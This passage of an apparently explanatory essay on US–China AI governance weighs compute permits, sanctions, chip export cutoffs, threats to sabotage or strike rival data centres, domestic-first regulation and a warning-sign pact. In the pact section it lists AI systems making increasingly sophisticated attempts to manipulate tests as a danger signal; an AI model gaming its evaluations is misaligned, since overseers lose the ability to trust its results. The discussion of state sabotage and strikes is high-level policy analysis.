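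Permits are unlikely to start a conflict, but states would argue over who gets them. Allocating them by the location of AI compute would give the United States about seven times as many as China, while allocating them by population would give China about four times as many as the United States. A cap on total compute also doesn't limit any single training run, so one company could buy most of the permits and train a model far more dangerous than a hundred small models. Carbon permits don't have this problem, because carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm and presents permits as one layer among several.

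### Sanctions and exclusion

Trade sanctions are most credible against countries that depend on an agreement's members, and much less credible between the United States and China. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. Wu reports that in September 2026 the two governments were still working on American concerns about supply.

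Heavier sanctions can also discourage honest states from joining. Suppose a country gains a net benefit of 6 from membership but faces a 5% chance of being wrongly sanctioned. A sanction that does 120 in damage would cancel that benefit, because the expected loss is also 6. Reducing false alarms therefore encourages states both to join and to comply, while increasing the penalty encourages only compliance.

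The threat of exclusion from the chip supply chain could work against most countries, since few could replace what they lost. The United States has already cut off much of China's access, so it would have to offer to lift restrictions in return for compliance. Almost no country could use the same threat against the United States. Taiwan and the Netherlands make products that American developers need, but both rely on American military support. An agreement enforced this way would therefore bind China and smaller states much more tightly than the United States, which has the most frontier developers, and China would have good reason to object. Cutting off chips also makes control of Taiwan's factories more valuable, which is dangerous because China and the United States could go to war over Taiwan.

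### Threats to disable a rival's project

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project, first through covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. If the threat works, each state has less reason to pursue superintelligence alone because it can't expect to gain from doing so.

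The idea has some basis in how states behave. A government that expected a rival to dominate it might consider sabotage anyway, and stating the threat openly could make its response more predictable. Giant data centres are also easy to find and hard to protect from missiles.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see several ways such deterrence could fail. Better security could make sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, leaving only missile strikes. A government might attack because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous model at a particular site. Both sides would also have to understand and believe the threat. Progress in algorithms and chips would eventually let a state do without large data centres. They still think deterrence deserves study as a temporary measure, particularly if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance seemed close.

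Of all the measures proposed, this threat is the most likely to cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. It is hardest to believe when carrying it out would mean attacking a nuclear power. A government might test it by continuing development, and its rival would then have to back down or risk a war. The threat could also undermine inspections, because governments may be reluctant to declare data centres if a rival could use the list to choose targets.

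### Domestic limits first or a treaty first

In Plan A, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. Lifland and colleagues, who work at the organisation that published the plan, now think it may be better to start with domestic regulation, partly because Chinese companies copy and steal from American ones. *America First* also raises the possibility of the United States slowing AI alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model.

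Opponents say the first country to move would lose its lead. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Gan's 12 months would still give Washington useful time, but only if most Chinese progress comes from American advances.

The type of domestic limit also matters. In Gan's scenario, where China keeps racing, a monthly risk limit and a minimum age for models used in AI research make an American catastrophe less likely but raise the risk to the world. They slow American developers most near the end, when China can catch up with very capable models. Requiring developers to reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety work spreads the delay more evenly over time.

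Many domestic measures avoid this problem because they barely slow anyone down. Incident reports, audits, better protection of model weights and a register of chips would reduce the United States' lead only slightly, and some would make Chinese copying harder. They would also provide the records and inspectors that a treaty needs. It therefore makes sense to adopt these measures first and to make any long halt in training depend on what China does.

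### A pact without trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that American restraint may not work without Chinese restraint, but that the two governments could make a pact without trusting each other or sharing values, as long as they agree on which catastrophes they both want to avoid. Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development steps would slow or stop when the signs appeared, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. Possible signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual growth in computing.

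A pact to stop only if warning signs appear asks less of governments than an immediate halt. States can sign whether or not they expect the signs to appear, so they don't have to agree on how great the danger is. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and harmful enough to the cheater, that states are better off complying. But most of the signs would appear first inside companies, and governments might avoid looking for evidence that would oblige them to stop. Some signs have arguably appeared already, since leading developers use AI for a growing share of their research. Unless the pact set numerical thresholds, each side could say that it was not yet time to stop.

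According to PYMNTS's summary of their argument, Mark MacCarthy and Schonander want the current talks to aim lower, because they think regular exchanges about testing and risk are more realistic than formal agreements or reciprocal concessions. McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that constrain Chinese development and, modestly, American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* questions that goal. Exchanges are easier to start and could build the confidence that states lack if they are in a stag hunt, but they would not remove the incentive to race if states are in a prisoner's dilemma.

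Some people expect serious limits only after a frightening event. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* describes how a treaty with China or a system of deterrence could suddenly become politically possible once the danger was obvious. The break-in at Hugging Face led to investigations and promises but no limit on training, so it would probably take something much worse, which might even be the catastrophe that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Governments that saw how dangerous AI was might also see how powerful it was and race harder, as Aschenbrenner's argument implies.

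Governments can make better use of a crisis if they have prepared for it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed their partial ban on nuclear tests about nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, but they had been negotiating since 1958.
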